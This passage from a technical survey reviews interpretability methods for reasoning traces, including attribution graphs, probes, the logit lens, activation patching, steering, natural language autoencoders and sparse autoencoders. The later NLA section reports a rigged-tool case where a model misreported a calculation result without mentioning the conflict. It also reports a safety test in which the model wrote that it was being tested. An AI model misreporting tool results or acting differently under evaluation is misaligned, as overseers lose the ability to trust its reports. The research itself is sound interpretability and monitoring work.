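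The deletion test may be partly to blame. FlashTrace explains the final answer, but the test masks parts of the prompt and then measures the probability of the reasoning and the answer together. A method can therefore score well by finding the parts of the prompt that the reasoning used directly, without any tracing. Nguyen warns against this kind of mismatch. DeltaTrace avoids it by taking the full response as its target, and its RISE on MATH was a third lower than FlashTrace's.

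Exhaustive rollout, a slower version of FlashTrace that traces every reasoning token separately at every hop, gives some idea of how much the shortcut loses. On MorehopQA, exhaustive rollout took 11.2 seconds per example and scored 0.116 on RISE, where lower is better, while FlashTrace took 0.72 seconds and scored 0.128. Pan and colleagues describe FlashTrace as matching exhaustive rollout, though its RISE score is about 10% worse. They also report that FlashTrace does poorly when evidence is spread thinly over many tokens, and that formatting and connecting words can receive more credit than their meaning warrants.

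They also caution that proximity measures how much of a token's representation reaches the target, not a direct causal effect. They rely on the deletion tests to connect proximity to causal effect.

Recursion seems to matter when the chain is long and the correct sources are known. In *Tokengeist*, Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026) traced answers back through the turns of conversations that included tool use. Their benchmark records what each answer depended on, through chains up to 17 steps deep. Across four models, single-pass attribution found 11–38% of the sources, while recursive attribution found 82–94%. Both methods were tested on whole turns, which are far easier to keep apart than tokens in a reasoning trace.

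### Adding up every path

Context Attribution via Graph Explanations (CAGE), from Walker and Ewetz, traces attribution back without a fixed limit on the number of hops. For each sentence the model wrote, it runs an ordinary attribution method over all earlier sentences, sets negative scores to zero, and rescales the rest to sum to 1. The results form a graph whose edges run from earlier sentences to later ones.

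Take the cookie problem with invented weights. Sentence A of the question gives the four batches of two dozen, and sentence B gives the 16 people. The line that reaches 8 dozen draws entirely on A. The line that reaches 96 draws 0.9 on the "8 dozen" line and 0.1 on A. The last line draws 0.6 on the "96" line and 0.4 on B. A direct attribution of the last line would give A nothing. CAGE multiplies the weights along each path and adds the paths together:

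$$0.6\times(0.9\times1+0.1)=0.6$$

A now gets 0.6 and B gets 0.4. With all the weights in a matrix $A$, one formula covers paths of every length:

$$Y=A+A^2+A^3+\dots=A(I-A)^{-1}$$

The sum ends by itself because no path can run backwards.

Walker and Ewetz tested the graph with five base methods. It improved RISE and MAS in every comparison they report, by 16% on average for school mathematics problems. The benefit depended on the base method. On Qwen 3 8B, RISE improved from 0.195 to 0.154 for a simple perturbation method, but only from 0.204 to 0.196 for Integrated Gradients.

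They also inserted the words "Unrelated sentence." between the sentences of each problem and checked whether each real sentence received between half and one and a half times an equal share of the credit. With the perturbation method, the proportion of real sentences in that range rose from around 0.2 to between 0.42 and 0.44, so more than half still fell outside it. An equal split is a debatable standard of fairness, though, since some sentences may matter more than others.

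Multiplying weights along a path assumes that credit flows into and out of a sentence in the same proportions. This can fail when a sentence contains more than one fact. If the model writes "There are 96 cookies and 16 people" and a later line uses only the 16, CAGE still sends part of the credit back to the cookies. CAGE also drops negative scores, which hides any sentence that made a later one less likely. Walker and Ewetz drop them because negative values can cancel and make the totals unstable. They describe CAGE as a structured abstraction, not a direct reading of the model's internal computation.

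Yuan and colleagues use a similar sum for models that take images as well as text, but give longer paths less weight. In one of their examples, the model's answer depends on an officer's cap in a photograph. Direct attribution ranked the cap 164th of 176 image patches, following the strongest path raised it to 51st, and adding all paths raised it to 2nd. On the MMStar benchmark, their method had a RISE deletion score of 0.180, compared with 0.204 for FlashTrace. Their method also rebalances credit between image and text, so the paths may not explain the whole difference.

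### Removing one step at a time

AttriCoT measures the links between steps by intervening on the text. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, divide the question and the response into units, such as sentences. They then fit a structural causal model, a set of equations that express each variable in terms of its causes. For the $t$-th unit of the response, $y_t$, the equation is

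$$\log P(y_t\mid\text{earlier text})\approx\sum_{s}\alpha_{s,t}\,\mathbb{I}(x_s)+\sum_{\tau<t}\beta_{\tau,t}\,\mathbb{I}(y_\tau)+\gamma_t$$

The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if a unit is present and 0 if the analyst has removed it. The coefficient $\alpha_{s,t}$ gives the influence of question unit $x_s$ on $y_t$, and $\beta_{\tau,t}$ gives the influence of an earlier step. In practice, the method averages the log-probability over the unit's tokens.

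By default, AttriCoT removes each unit once and rescores the remaining text. One forward pass measures how a removal affects every later unit, so scoring the links between all pairs in a 50-unit trace takes about 50 passes. CAGE also produces links between all pairs, but AttriCoT needs only the model's output probabilities.

The causal model adds less than its name suggests. Because the method removes one unit at a time and fits the regression without a penalty, each coefficient is just the drop in log-probability when that unit is removed. Like other methods that remove one unit at a time, it therefore misses redundant units, which is a serious problem for reasoning traces because models restate their results so often. Removing some units in pairs as well doubled the compute but hardly improved the scores, and a linear equation has no term for two units that can substitute for each other.

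To test the rankings, Wei and colleagues removed up to 20% of the earlier units, most important first, and measured the area under the curve of the drop in log-probability, where higher is better. Like AttriCoT, the closest competing method masks one sentence at a time, but it measures the change with KL divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, AttriCoT scored 231 against 196 for a reasoning model based on Llama, and 167 against 161 for Qwen3-8B. On logic puzzles, the competing method was marginally ahead for Qwen3-8B. AttriCoT ranks steps by the same quantity the test measures, which may account for some of its lead.

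The researchers also asked a much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, to read the traces and rank the steps. Even with a worked example, it scored only 136 and 72 on the same two models. A step's apparent importance to a reader is evidently a poor guide to how much the later text depends on it.

*ReasoningFlow* (2026) maps how the sentences of a reasoning trace relate to each other as text, such as which earlier step a later one builds on. In traces from the model QwQ-32B on competition mathematics, scores from sentence masking did not match those relations. This may be because the scores are noisy, particularly over long distances, or because the model doesn't use its sentences in the way their wording implies. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

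### Scoring whole segments

Wang, Liu and Ren (2026), in *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces*, go back to Integrated Gradients but look for the stretches of a trace that matter most. They cut the trace at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" and score every token for its effect on the prediction of the correct answer. For a segment $S$ with $N$ tokens $o_n$, they calculate two numbers:

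$$\text{Strength}(S)=\frac{\sum_n|\mathrm{IG}(o_n)|}{\sqrt N},\qquad \text{Consistency}(S)=\frac{\big|\sum_n\mathrm{IG}(o_n)\big|}{\sum_n|\mathrm{IG}(o_n)|}$$

A segment with token scores of 3, −2, 1 and 2 has a strength of 8/2 = 4 and a consistency of 4/8 = 0.5. Wang and colleagues treat a segment as important if it has high strength without very high consistency. They take a mix of positive and negative scores as a sign of reflection, and scores of the same sign as a sign of shallow explanation or badly mistaken reasoning.

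In traces from a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, 30–40% of the segments held about 80% of the total attribution strength, whether the final answer was right or wrong. To check the selection, Wang and colleagues added segments one by one and sampled 32 answers after each to see how often the model was right. Important segments raised that rate more than the others did. Training models on the important segments alone improved accuracy by up to 4.7% and shortened responses by up to 18% compared with training on full traces. The scores are therefore useful for training, but these gains don't show that they accurately reflect how the model reached its answers.

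Wang and colleagues chose Integrated Gradients because they think removal methods underrate early steps. If the analyst removes the model's first analysis of the problem but leaves everything built on it, the answer hardly changes. They argue that Integrated Gradients captures indirect as well as direct influence, which is only partly true. The method fades all the segments together, so an early step can get credit at points where later restatements of it are also faded. The early step's effect can also pass through the activations at later positions. But the later words are themselves inputs, so the gradients don't measure whether the model would have written different ones if the early step had changed.

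### Is a map of influence a decision sequence?

These maps do show something about how a trace unfolds. Wei and colleagues found that the question influences the first steps most, loses influence as the model builds on its own text, and regains it between roughly the middle of the trace and four fifths of the way through. They suggest that the model is then checking a result against the question. On harder problems, the influence returned later. *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks* (2026) compared correct and incorrect traces for the same prompts and found that, in a model's early layers, correct traces kept a visible link to the question, while incorrect ones depended mostly on what the model had just written. This difference might help flag a failing trace, but it doesn't establish whether the lost link caused the error.

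*How Does Reasoning Flow?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) built a graph from attention weights, kept only the paths that reach the answer, and measured how much influence passed through each token. It then tested the ranking by blocking attention to 20% of the tokens and letting the model generate again, which is more demanding than rescoring a fixed response. The answer changed in 45.9% of cases when the blocked tokens had the highest flow, 29.5% when they were random and 14.9% when they had the lowest flow. So the ranking did pick out tokens the model needed, but many of them were punctuation marks, line breaks, operators and repeated variable names, where the model seems to gather information for later use. Knowing that a line break is important does little to explain why the model chose one approach over another.

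The maps therefore show only dependence between steps, one of the four things an explanation of a trajectory has to establish. They don't show what the model had concluded at any point, because their units are pieces of text, not conclusions. They also don't show when the model settled on an answer, because a sentence can strongly influence the final token even if the answer was nearly certain before the model wrote that sentence.

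CAGE, AttriCoT, FlashTrace and segment scores all explain one fixed trace, so they don't account for alternatives the model could have written. Suppose a model starts the cookie problem by dividing, gets one and a half cookies per batch, writes that the fraction looks wrong, and starts again by multiplying. The rest of the trace never mentions the first attempt. Removing that attempt and rescoring the rest would barely change the probability of the final 6, so the attempt would get a low score. It may still be the reason the model multiplied, but testing this would require removing the attempt and letting the model write a new continuation.

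## What do probes, lenses and patching show about intermediate steps?

Attribution scores measure how strongly pieces of text influence one another, but a model may reach conclusions that it never writes down, such as identifying Darwin before answering "Shrewsbury". Researchers look for such conclusions by reading activations with a probe or the logit lens, and test whether they affect the answer by patching or steering the activations.

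### Reading an activation

A linear probe tests for one piece of information. Suppose a model answers a set of yes-or-no questions, and a researcher records its activation $h$ at the last token of each question, always at the same layer. The probe learns a weight for every number in the activation, adds up the weighted numbers and converts the sum into a probability. Wang and Xu (2025), in *ThoughtProbe*, use the standard version, logistic regression:

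$$P(\text{yes}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Here $w$ holds the weights and $b$ is a constant. A simpler way to find $w$ is to subtract the average activation for "no" from the average for "yes". If the averages are (1, 1) for "no" and (3, 1) for "yes", $w$ is (2, 0), so the probe's output depends only on the first number in the activation.

A flexible probe may do well by learning the task itself instead of reading the answer from the activations. To detect this, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed control tasks, in which the same probe is trained on arbitrary labels. If it does well on those too, its success on the real labels is weak evidence that the activations contain the answer. Accuracy on new examples matters as well. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) trained four probes of increasing size to read a model's eventual answer from its activations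 before it began to reason. As the probes grew, accuracy on the training examples rose from 30% to 96%, but accuracy on new examples stayed between 16% and 19%, about the level of guessing.

A probe can also miss information that is present in the activations. Researchers can test for this by adding a known signal. When Han and colleagues added the correct answer's vector at a tenth of full strength, the accuracy of one of their probes rose from 22% to 32%. That probe could therefore detect a signal of that form, but the model's own signal might take another form.

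As with the Othello board, even a probe that passes these checks shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) also notes this limit.

The logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, needs no training. It takes an activation from layer $\ell$ and applies the final step of the network to it, as if the remaining layers did not exist:

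$$p_\ell=\operatorname{softmax}\big(W_U\,\operatorname{LN}(h_\ell)\big)$$

The logit lens applies the model's unembedding matrix, $W_U$, to an intermediate layer's hidden state to get a probability for every token in the vocabulary. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), the lens gave the bridge entity, which links the two hops, a high probability by layer 5 of a model trained on two-hop questions. The lens can miss information in early layers because $W_U$ was trained on the last layer's output, and it can only show information as single tokens.

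### Changing an activation

Activation patching tests whether the model uses what an activation contains. Suppose a model gives "Shrewsbury" a probability of 0.8 in answer to the question about *The Origin of Species*. A researcher runs the model again with *Hamlet* as the title, copies the activation at the end of the title, and puts it in the same place in the first run. If the probability of "Shrewsbury" falls to 0.3, the effect of the patch is 0.5. In general, for token position $i$ and layer $\ell$,

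$$\text{effect}(i,\ell)=P_{\text{clean}}(\text{answer})-P_{\text{patched}}^{(i,\ell)}(\text{answer})$$

*Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula but creates the second run by adding random noise to the subject of the question.

A large effect shows that the model used something in the activation, but patching replaces the whole vector. The *Hamlet* activation carries the title as well as the author, so a switch to Stratford-upon-Avon would not prove that the model used Shakespeare as an intermediate step. A better test would add a patch from a question about *The Descent of Man*, another of Darwin's books. If the model relies on the author, the answer should still be "Shrewsbury" after that patch.

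Steering changes an activation in one direction only. The researcher adds a multiple of a vector such as the probe's $w$:

$$\tilde h=h+\alpha w$$

If $w$ points from "no" to "yes", a positive $\alpha$ should make "yes" more likely. Strong steering in any direction can disrupt a model, so Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, 2026) also steered in random directions orthogonal to $w$, with the same strength. On yes-or-no questions, this changed up to about half of the answers, as expected if the model were guessing. Steering along $w$ therefore counts as evidence only if it changes a larger share of answers.

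### Two hops in one forward pass

*Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to find reasoning steps inside a model. Its method, MechanisticProbe, used attention patterns to recover a reasoning tree, which shows how the steps of a solution combine. Hou and colleagues tested it on GPT-2, which had to find the k-th smallest number in a list, and LLaMA, which answered simple reasoning questions in words. The probe detected the tree for most examples, which they took as a sign that the models often reason in steps. However, recovering a tree from attention does not by itself show that the model's answer depended on it.

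In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) later looked for the bridge entity itself. They gave LLaMA-2 models prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. To test the first hop, they compared each prompt with one about a different song, such as "Thriller". With the logit lens, the bridge entity had a higher probability for the original prompt in about 70% of cases, compared with 50% by chance.

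To test the second hop, they changed the activation so that it encoded Wonder more strongly. In 60% of cases, this brought the model's answer closer to the one it gave when asked directly about Wonder's mother. Both hops worked together 40% of the time, against 25% by chance. This rate varied widely by question type, and was over 80% for up to 23% of types. Larger models did better on the first hop but not on the second.

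*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) investigated where in the network each hop happens. It used Patchscopes, a technique for generating a description of an activation with the model. The researcher writes a second prompt that contains entries such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East" and ends with a placeholder, "x". The researcher then replaces the activation at "x" with the one under study, and the model continues the text, ideally with a name and a short description.

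In LLaMA 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the bridge entity first appeared at the end of the first-hop phrase, around layer 9 on average. The final answer appeared at the last token around layer 13 or 14. These averages come from questions the model answered correctly, and Patchscopes detected the bridge entity in only 46% of them. When the model answered each hop correctly on its own but got the combined question wrong, both the bridge entity and the answer tended to appear about three layers later.

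Biran and colleagues suspected that, in the failures, the model had finished the first hop too late for the remaining layers to look up the second fact. They copied activations from later layers back into earlier ones to give the model more layers for that lookup. At least one of these "back-patches" produced the right answer in up to 66% of failures. This figure depends on choosing the best pair of layers for each question, so it shows what the model could do with more depth, not how reliably back-patching corrects errors.

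Longer chains complicate the picture. Liu and colleagues used Patchscopes on questions of up to four hops and recorded the average layer at which each item first became readable in Llama 3 8B:

| Number of hops | First bridge entity, at the subject | Final answer, at the last token |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |

On four-hop questions, the answer could be read from earlier layers than the first bridge entity. This doesn't fit a model that works through the hops in order, layer by layer. Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many related facts at once, including possible answers, and that later attention layers select among them. The model could also produce this pattern by guessing from the question's wording, since a question that asks for a continent has few possible answers. Readings from early layers are also noisy, although the four-hop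 result held after Liu and colleagues applied their filters.

The shortcut from book to town remains a problem for all this work, and *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) calls the evidence for hidden steps suggestive but not definitive. To limit such shortcuts, Biran and colleagues dropped any question the model could still answer with either the song or the word "performer" removed. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training.

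Tests with invented facts control better for memorised answers. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o could not combine two invented facts without writing out the intermediate step, but could combine an invented fact with a real one. The models could not have memorised answers that depend on an invented fact, so the second result shows that hidden two-hop reasoning does occur.

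The ability to reason through hidden intermediate steps seems to develop slowly. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, could not reliably beat guessing on a seven-sentence puzzle about birth years that needed two hops. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) studied a larger model, Gemma-2-27B, on geography puzzles and traced the bridge, the intermediate answer that links the two hops, to a very small set of attention heads. Models therefore do use hidden steps in some cases, but neither a right answer nor a readable bridge is enough to show that a model used one on a given question.

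### Reading the answer before the model writes it

The same tools can follow a model across tokens. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested how early they could predict the final answers of two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on multiple-choice questions. Ordinary linear probes, which use one token's activation, did no better than chance. An attention probe, which learns how to weight and combine all the activations so far to predict A, B, C or D, worked much better. Boppana and colleagues trained it on traces cut off at random points.

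They compared the probe with two other methods. One cut the trace short and made the model answer immediately. The other asked a second language model, the monitor, whether the text so far had settled on an answer. On MMLU, which mostly tests recall of facts, the probe was accurate from the start of the trace, long before the monitor could detect an answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually.

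Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the rates at which the probe and the monitor improved. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. They describe the MMLU traces as "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing after it has become confident of its answer. The contrast between benchmarks was weaker for GPT-OSS, with 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond. Model size also mattered. In the smallest model they tested, with 1.5 billion parameters, the answer to an MMLU question became readable mainly in the second half of the trace.

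The probe is useful in practice whichever interpretation is right. Stopping the model once the probe's confidence was high reduced token use by up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

Cox and colleagues found answers even earlier, in instruction-tuned models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters that were not specialised for reasoning. They probed the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and measured AUC, the chance that a random "yes" case scores higher than a random "no" case (0.5 is guessing). AUC was at least 0.98 for spotting anachronisms and judging social behaviour, 0.81 to 0.96 for judging statements about sport, and only 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction, where written reasoning helped most. A linear probe could succeed in this study because it always read the same position, whereas Boppana and colleagues needed a probe that worked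 anywhere in a long trace.

Other probes estimate whether the reasoning is going well. Cox and colleagues describe work by Zhang and colleagues (2025), who trained a small network to predict whether a model's intermediate answer was correct and used it to decide when to stop. Wang and Xu trained probes to distinguish step-by-step solutions from bare answers, and found that correct solutions scored higher than incorrect ones. Using the scores to choose among continuations raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on school mathematics to 38%, compared with 34% for the best rival method. Such probes may instead detect something that correlates with correctness, such as how easy the problem is.

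Activations also hold information about the reasoning process. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) used linear probes to estimate how far through a trace the model was, though the signal weakened in longer traces. Venhoff and colleagues (2025), cited by Cox and colleagues, found activation directions in reasoning models for testing examples, estimating uncertainty and backtracking. A backtracking direction could help locate where a model changes course, but it would not identify which conclusion the model is dropping.

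Patching is a stronger test than probing of whether a reasoning trace's activations contain a solution the model can use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) took single activations from reasoning traces and patched them into runs where the model had to answer directly. On average, 17% of the activations from LLaMA 3.1 8B and 28% of those from Qwen 2.5 7B led the model to the answer. The model can evidently use what these activations contain, but the result doesn't show that it did so in the original trace.

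### Does an early answer mean an early decision?

A probe may predict a model's final answer early in its reasoning, before that answer is fixed. The probe might be reading a default that later reasoning could still overturn, or a guess that has no effect on the outcome.

Cox and colleagues' results show that a model can have an answer before it starts reasoning and still change it. In the anachronism task, their probes predicted the answer almost perfectly before the reasoning began. When they removed the reasoning, most models kept most of their answers, so these models did not need the reasoning to reach those answers. But when they replaced the reasoning with a version containing a mistake, every model changed more than half of the answers tested.

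The steering results partly support the idea that the early signal matters. Pushing along the probe's direction changed answers more often than pushing in random directions. It also changed the reasoning. In one case, the model wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi was a basketball player and drew the wrong conclusion from that. But Cox and colleagues pushed at every token after the prompt, including those that state the answer, so part of the effect may have come from biasing the last few words. In the one reasoning model they tested, they could read the answer with some success but had little success changing it.

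They also doubt that the probe finds anything as specific as "my answer is A". Applying the logit lens to the probe's direction produced general concepts such as "impossible". A model may represent a statement as impossible immediately after reading it, which is enough for a probe to predict the answer.

Later in a trace, a probe may simply be picking up the next word. Han and colleagues tested this with puzzles that have several named candidates. They chose the moment just before the model first named a wrong candidate, at a point when it had not yet named the right one. They then trained two probes of the same design on the same activations, one to predict the next name and the other to predict the final answer:

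| Model | Next name (guessing) | Final answer (guessing) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 97% (23%) | 22% (19%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87% (24%) | 24% (19%) |

The probe could reliably identify the final answer only just before the model wrote it. In Qwen3.5-4B, probe accuracy was 18% sixteen tokens before the conclusion named the answer, 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before. A researcher who probed only for the final answer at that last position might have concluded that the model had already determined its answer, when the probe could have been detecting the next word.

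However, this does not explain every early reading. Han and colleagues ran a similar comparison on Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode on, using MMLU questions and an attention probe like that of Boppana and colleagues. This time the final answer was much easier to read than the next option, with accuracy 63 percentage points above the baseline compared with 23. Even before the trace had mentioned any option, accuracy for the final answer was 40 points above the baseline.

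The probe also did not seem to be solving the questions itself. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's wrong answer 80% of the time and the correct answer 12% of the time. The two experiments differ in model, task, probe and positions, and Han and colleagues' attempt to separate these factors failed because some probes did not train properly. So for easy multiple-choice questions, there is good evidence that models represent a likely answer from early on, but much less evidence about when that answer becomes final.

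Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost exclusively in traces where the probe's confidence shifted a great deal. But their results were inconsistent on whether the shift and the backtracking occurred at the same point in the trace, so a "Wait" in the text does not reliably mark when the model made a decision.

### Turning activations into sentences

A probe can only find what its designer chose to test for. Patchscopes was an early way around this limit, since the model could respond with any name or description. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained models specifically to describe activations. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, which both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives one activation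 in place of a token and writes a description of it. The reconstructor tries to reproduce the activation from the description alone.

If $h$ is the activation, $z$ the description and $R(z)$ the reconstruction, training reduces the average squared error

$$\lVert h-R(z)\rVert^2$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbaliser by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for descriptions that lead to smaller reconstruction errors. The finished systems scored 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect.

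This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. Without initial training, the verbaliser produced nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both parts on summaries written by another language model, Claude Opus 4.5. They had asked Claude to describe what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of a text. This training gives the verbaliser a readable style, but it also teaches it to write plausible accounts of a model's thinking before it has learned to reconstruct anything.

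One test of whether the NLA had learned more than style used a poem that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of this line, the NLA's description of an activation in Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned "rabbit" as a likely rhyme. The researchers edited the description to refer to a mouse, a house and cheese, reconstructed an activation from each version, and steered the model along the difference between the two activations. This worked about half the time, producing lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

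The word "mouse" was in the edit, so the steering may simply have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoided this problem. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd numbers more common, and worked more effectively than steering in a random direction. Because the edit did not mention odd numbers, this is better evidence that the description captured something the model used. However, the setup is fragile, and the behaviour did not seem to replicate on the public version of the model.

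NLA descriptions also often contained false claims, at a rate that stayed roughly flat during training. Descriptions of the poem quoted earlier lines that did not exist, and a description of a text on Korean history named a source that the text never mentioned. Claims about general themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim tended to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

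All those checks concern claims that a researcher can verify by reading the text, but a claim that the model "is planning to rhyme" can't be verified that way. The verbaliser is a full language model, so it might infer a plan from a faint sign of a rabbit in a poem, even if the activation contains no such plan. A linear probe has much less capacity to do this. Agreement between two explanations doesn't establish that either is correct. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) train a model to describe single SAE features and score it by agreement with earlier descriptions, but they note that those descriptions are not an established ground truth.

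### What a row of readings leaves open

Readings from successive tokens give a rough timeline, which the attribution maps lack. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In five such conversations, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found references to that language in the NLA descriptions well before the model wrote any of it. This made them suspect faulty training data, and they later found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response.

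The order of readings can also help researchers choose between explanations. In another case, a user asked for a calculation whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the model's code tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The NLA descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model misreported the tool's result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy at that point and had not planned to deceive.

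That conclusion relies partly on the absence of earlier readings, which is weak evidence. In a safety test where the model sometimes wrote that it was being tested, NLA readings from 50 random tokens detected this less often than reading the text did. Even readings from tokens next to the written statement gave no sign of it. Sampling is hard to avoid because the NLA generates about 500 tokens to describe each activation, which makes running it on every token impractical for texts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

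A complete row would still not establish causes. Suppose that, in the cookie problem, a probe reads "6" at every token after the question. Several different processes could produce those same readings. The model may have worked out the answer at once and carried it forward, or recalculated it from the question at each token. Or the early 6 may have been a guess with no influence, and the model may have calculated the final 6 from the written 96 and 16.

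To distinguish between them, a researcher could patch in early activations from a version of the problem with 32 people, where the answer is 3. If the final answer stayed at 6, the early reading might have been irrelevant, or the words "96 divided by 16" might have corrected the change, so the researcher would have to let the model rewrite the rest of the trace after the patch. For the calculation with the rigged tool, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used attribution graphs, which indicated that the model's earlier 491 had outweighed the tool's 492.

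Han and colleagues used this kind of patch on their candidate puzzles. Just before Qwen3.5-4B named one candidate, they replaced its activation with the one from just before it named another. The model then named the other candidate in 70% of cases, against 9% when the replacement came from a random position. But the final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without a swap. The experiment was exploratory, and one would expect an activation just before a name to affect that name. Even so, a row of readings from such a trace would show the model moving from one candidate to the next, but not that changing a candidate hardly ever changed the answer.

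## Do sparse autoencoder features identify reasoning?

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no list of concepts in advance. It learns a large dictionary of directions from the activations and expresses each activation as a sum of a few of these directions. If one direction represented "dropping a failed approach", a researcher could follow it through a reasoning trace to see where the model changed course. Several groups have reported features of roughly this kind. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested such features adversarially in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* and found none that passed.

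### How an SAE splits up an activation

Single neurons are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) explains that the likely reason is superposition, which means that a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions. For example, a two-dimensional space has room for only two directions at right angles, but it can represent three concepts if their directions overlap somewhat. The overlap does little harm as long as few concepts are present at once.

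An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation $x$ into a longer list of strengths $z$, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from that list:

$$z=\operatorname{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one SAE feature. If every direction has length 1, training minimises

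$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i$$

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero.

Suppose activations have two dimensions and the dictionary has three features, which someone has labelled "arithmetic", "cooking" and "doubt". Their directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The model has just written that one and a half cookies per batch looks wrong, and its activation is (3.6, 0.8). The encoder has rows (1, −0.75), (−1, 1) and (0, 1.25) and no bias terms. Applied to this activation, it gives 3, −2.8 and 1, and ReLU changes the −2.8 to 0. The decoder then adds 3 × (1, 0) and 1 × (0.6, 0.8), which recovers (3.6, 0.8) exactly.

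The same activation also equals 3.6 of "arithmetic" plus 0.8 of "cooking". Both versions reconstruct it perfectly with two active features, but the penalty is lower for the one with "doubt" because its strengths total 4 rather than 4.4. The activation alone doesn't determine which concepts are in it.

As a side effect, the penalty makes the active features weaker than they should be, which Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe as shrinkage in *Thinking vs. NoThinking*. Top-K SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the $k$ strongest features.

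In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE with 65,536 features on 4,096-dimensional activations from DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a reasoning model. On average, 85 features were active at each token. Together they accounted for 84.2% of the variance in the activations, so a list of active features leaves out about a sixth of the variance.

To explain one output, a researcher measures how much each active feature contributed to it. At the last layer this is simple, if we ignore the final rescaling. Suppose the column of $W_U$ for the token "Wait" is (0.5, 2). The token's logit is then 3.4, of which "arithmetic" contributes 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 and "doubt" contributes 1.9, even though "doubt" is the weaker feature. At earlier layers, the activation passes through the rest of the network before it affects the logit, so the researcher sets one feature's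 strength to zero, which subtracts its part from the activation, and runs the remaining layers to see how the logit changes.

### Where the labels come from

SAE features have no labels when training ends. Researchers usually label a feature by showing another language model the passages where it is most active and asking what they have in common. Liu and Deng object that this method only finds a correlation. The label describes the text in which the feature appears, but does not show what would change if the feature were missing.

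They work from the weights instead, calculating which output tokens each feature promotes. One feature in Gemma-2-9B promotes "freezer", "refrigeration" and "ice". By their thresholds, only about a quarter of the features in two Gemma-2 models promote a coherent set of tokens like this. In Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, they removed such features one at a time and compared the effect with that of removing another feature from the same layer. Removing the token-promoting feature changed the logit of its associated token more in 88–100% of the pairs. So some features have a clear and testable effect on the next token. Others may, for example, change which positions later tokens attend to, and a label based on text could easily miss this.

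### Features that respond near "wait"

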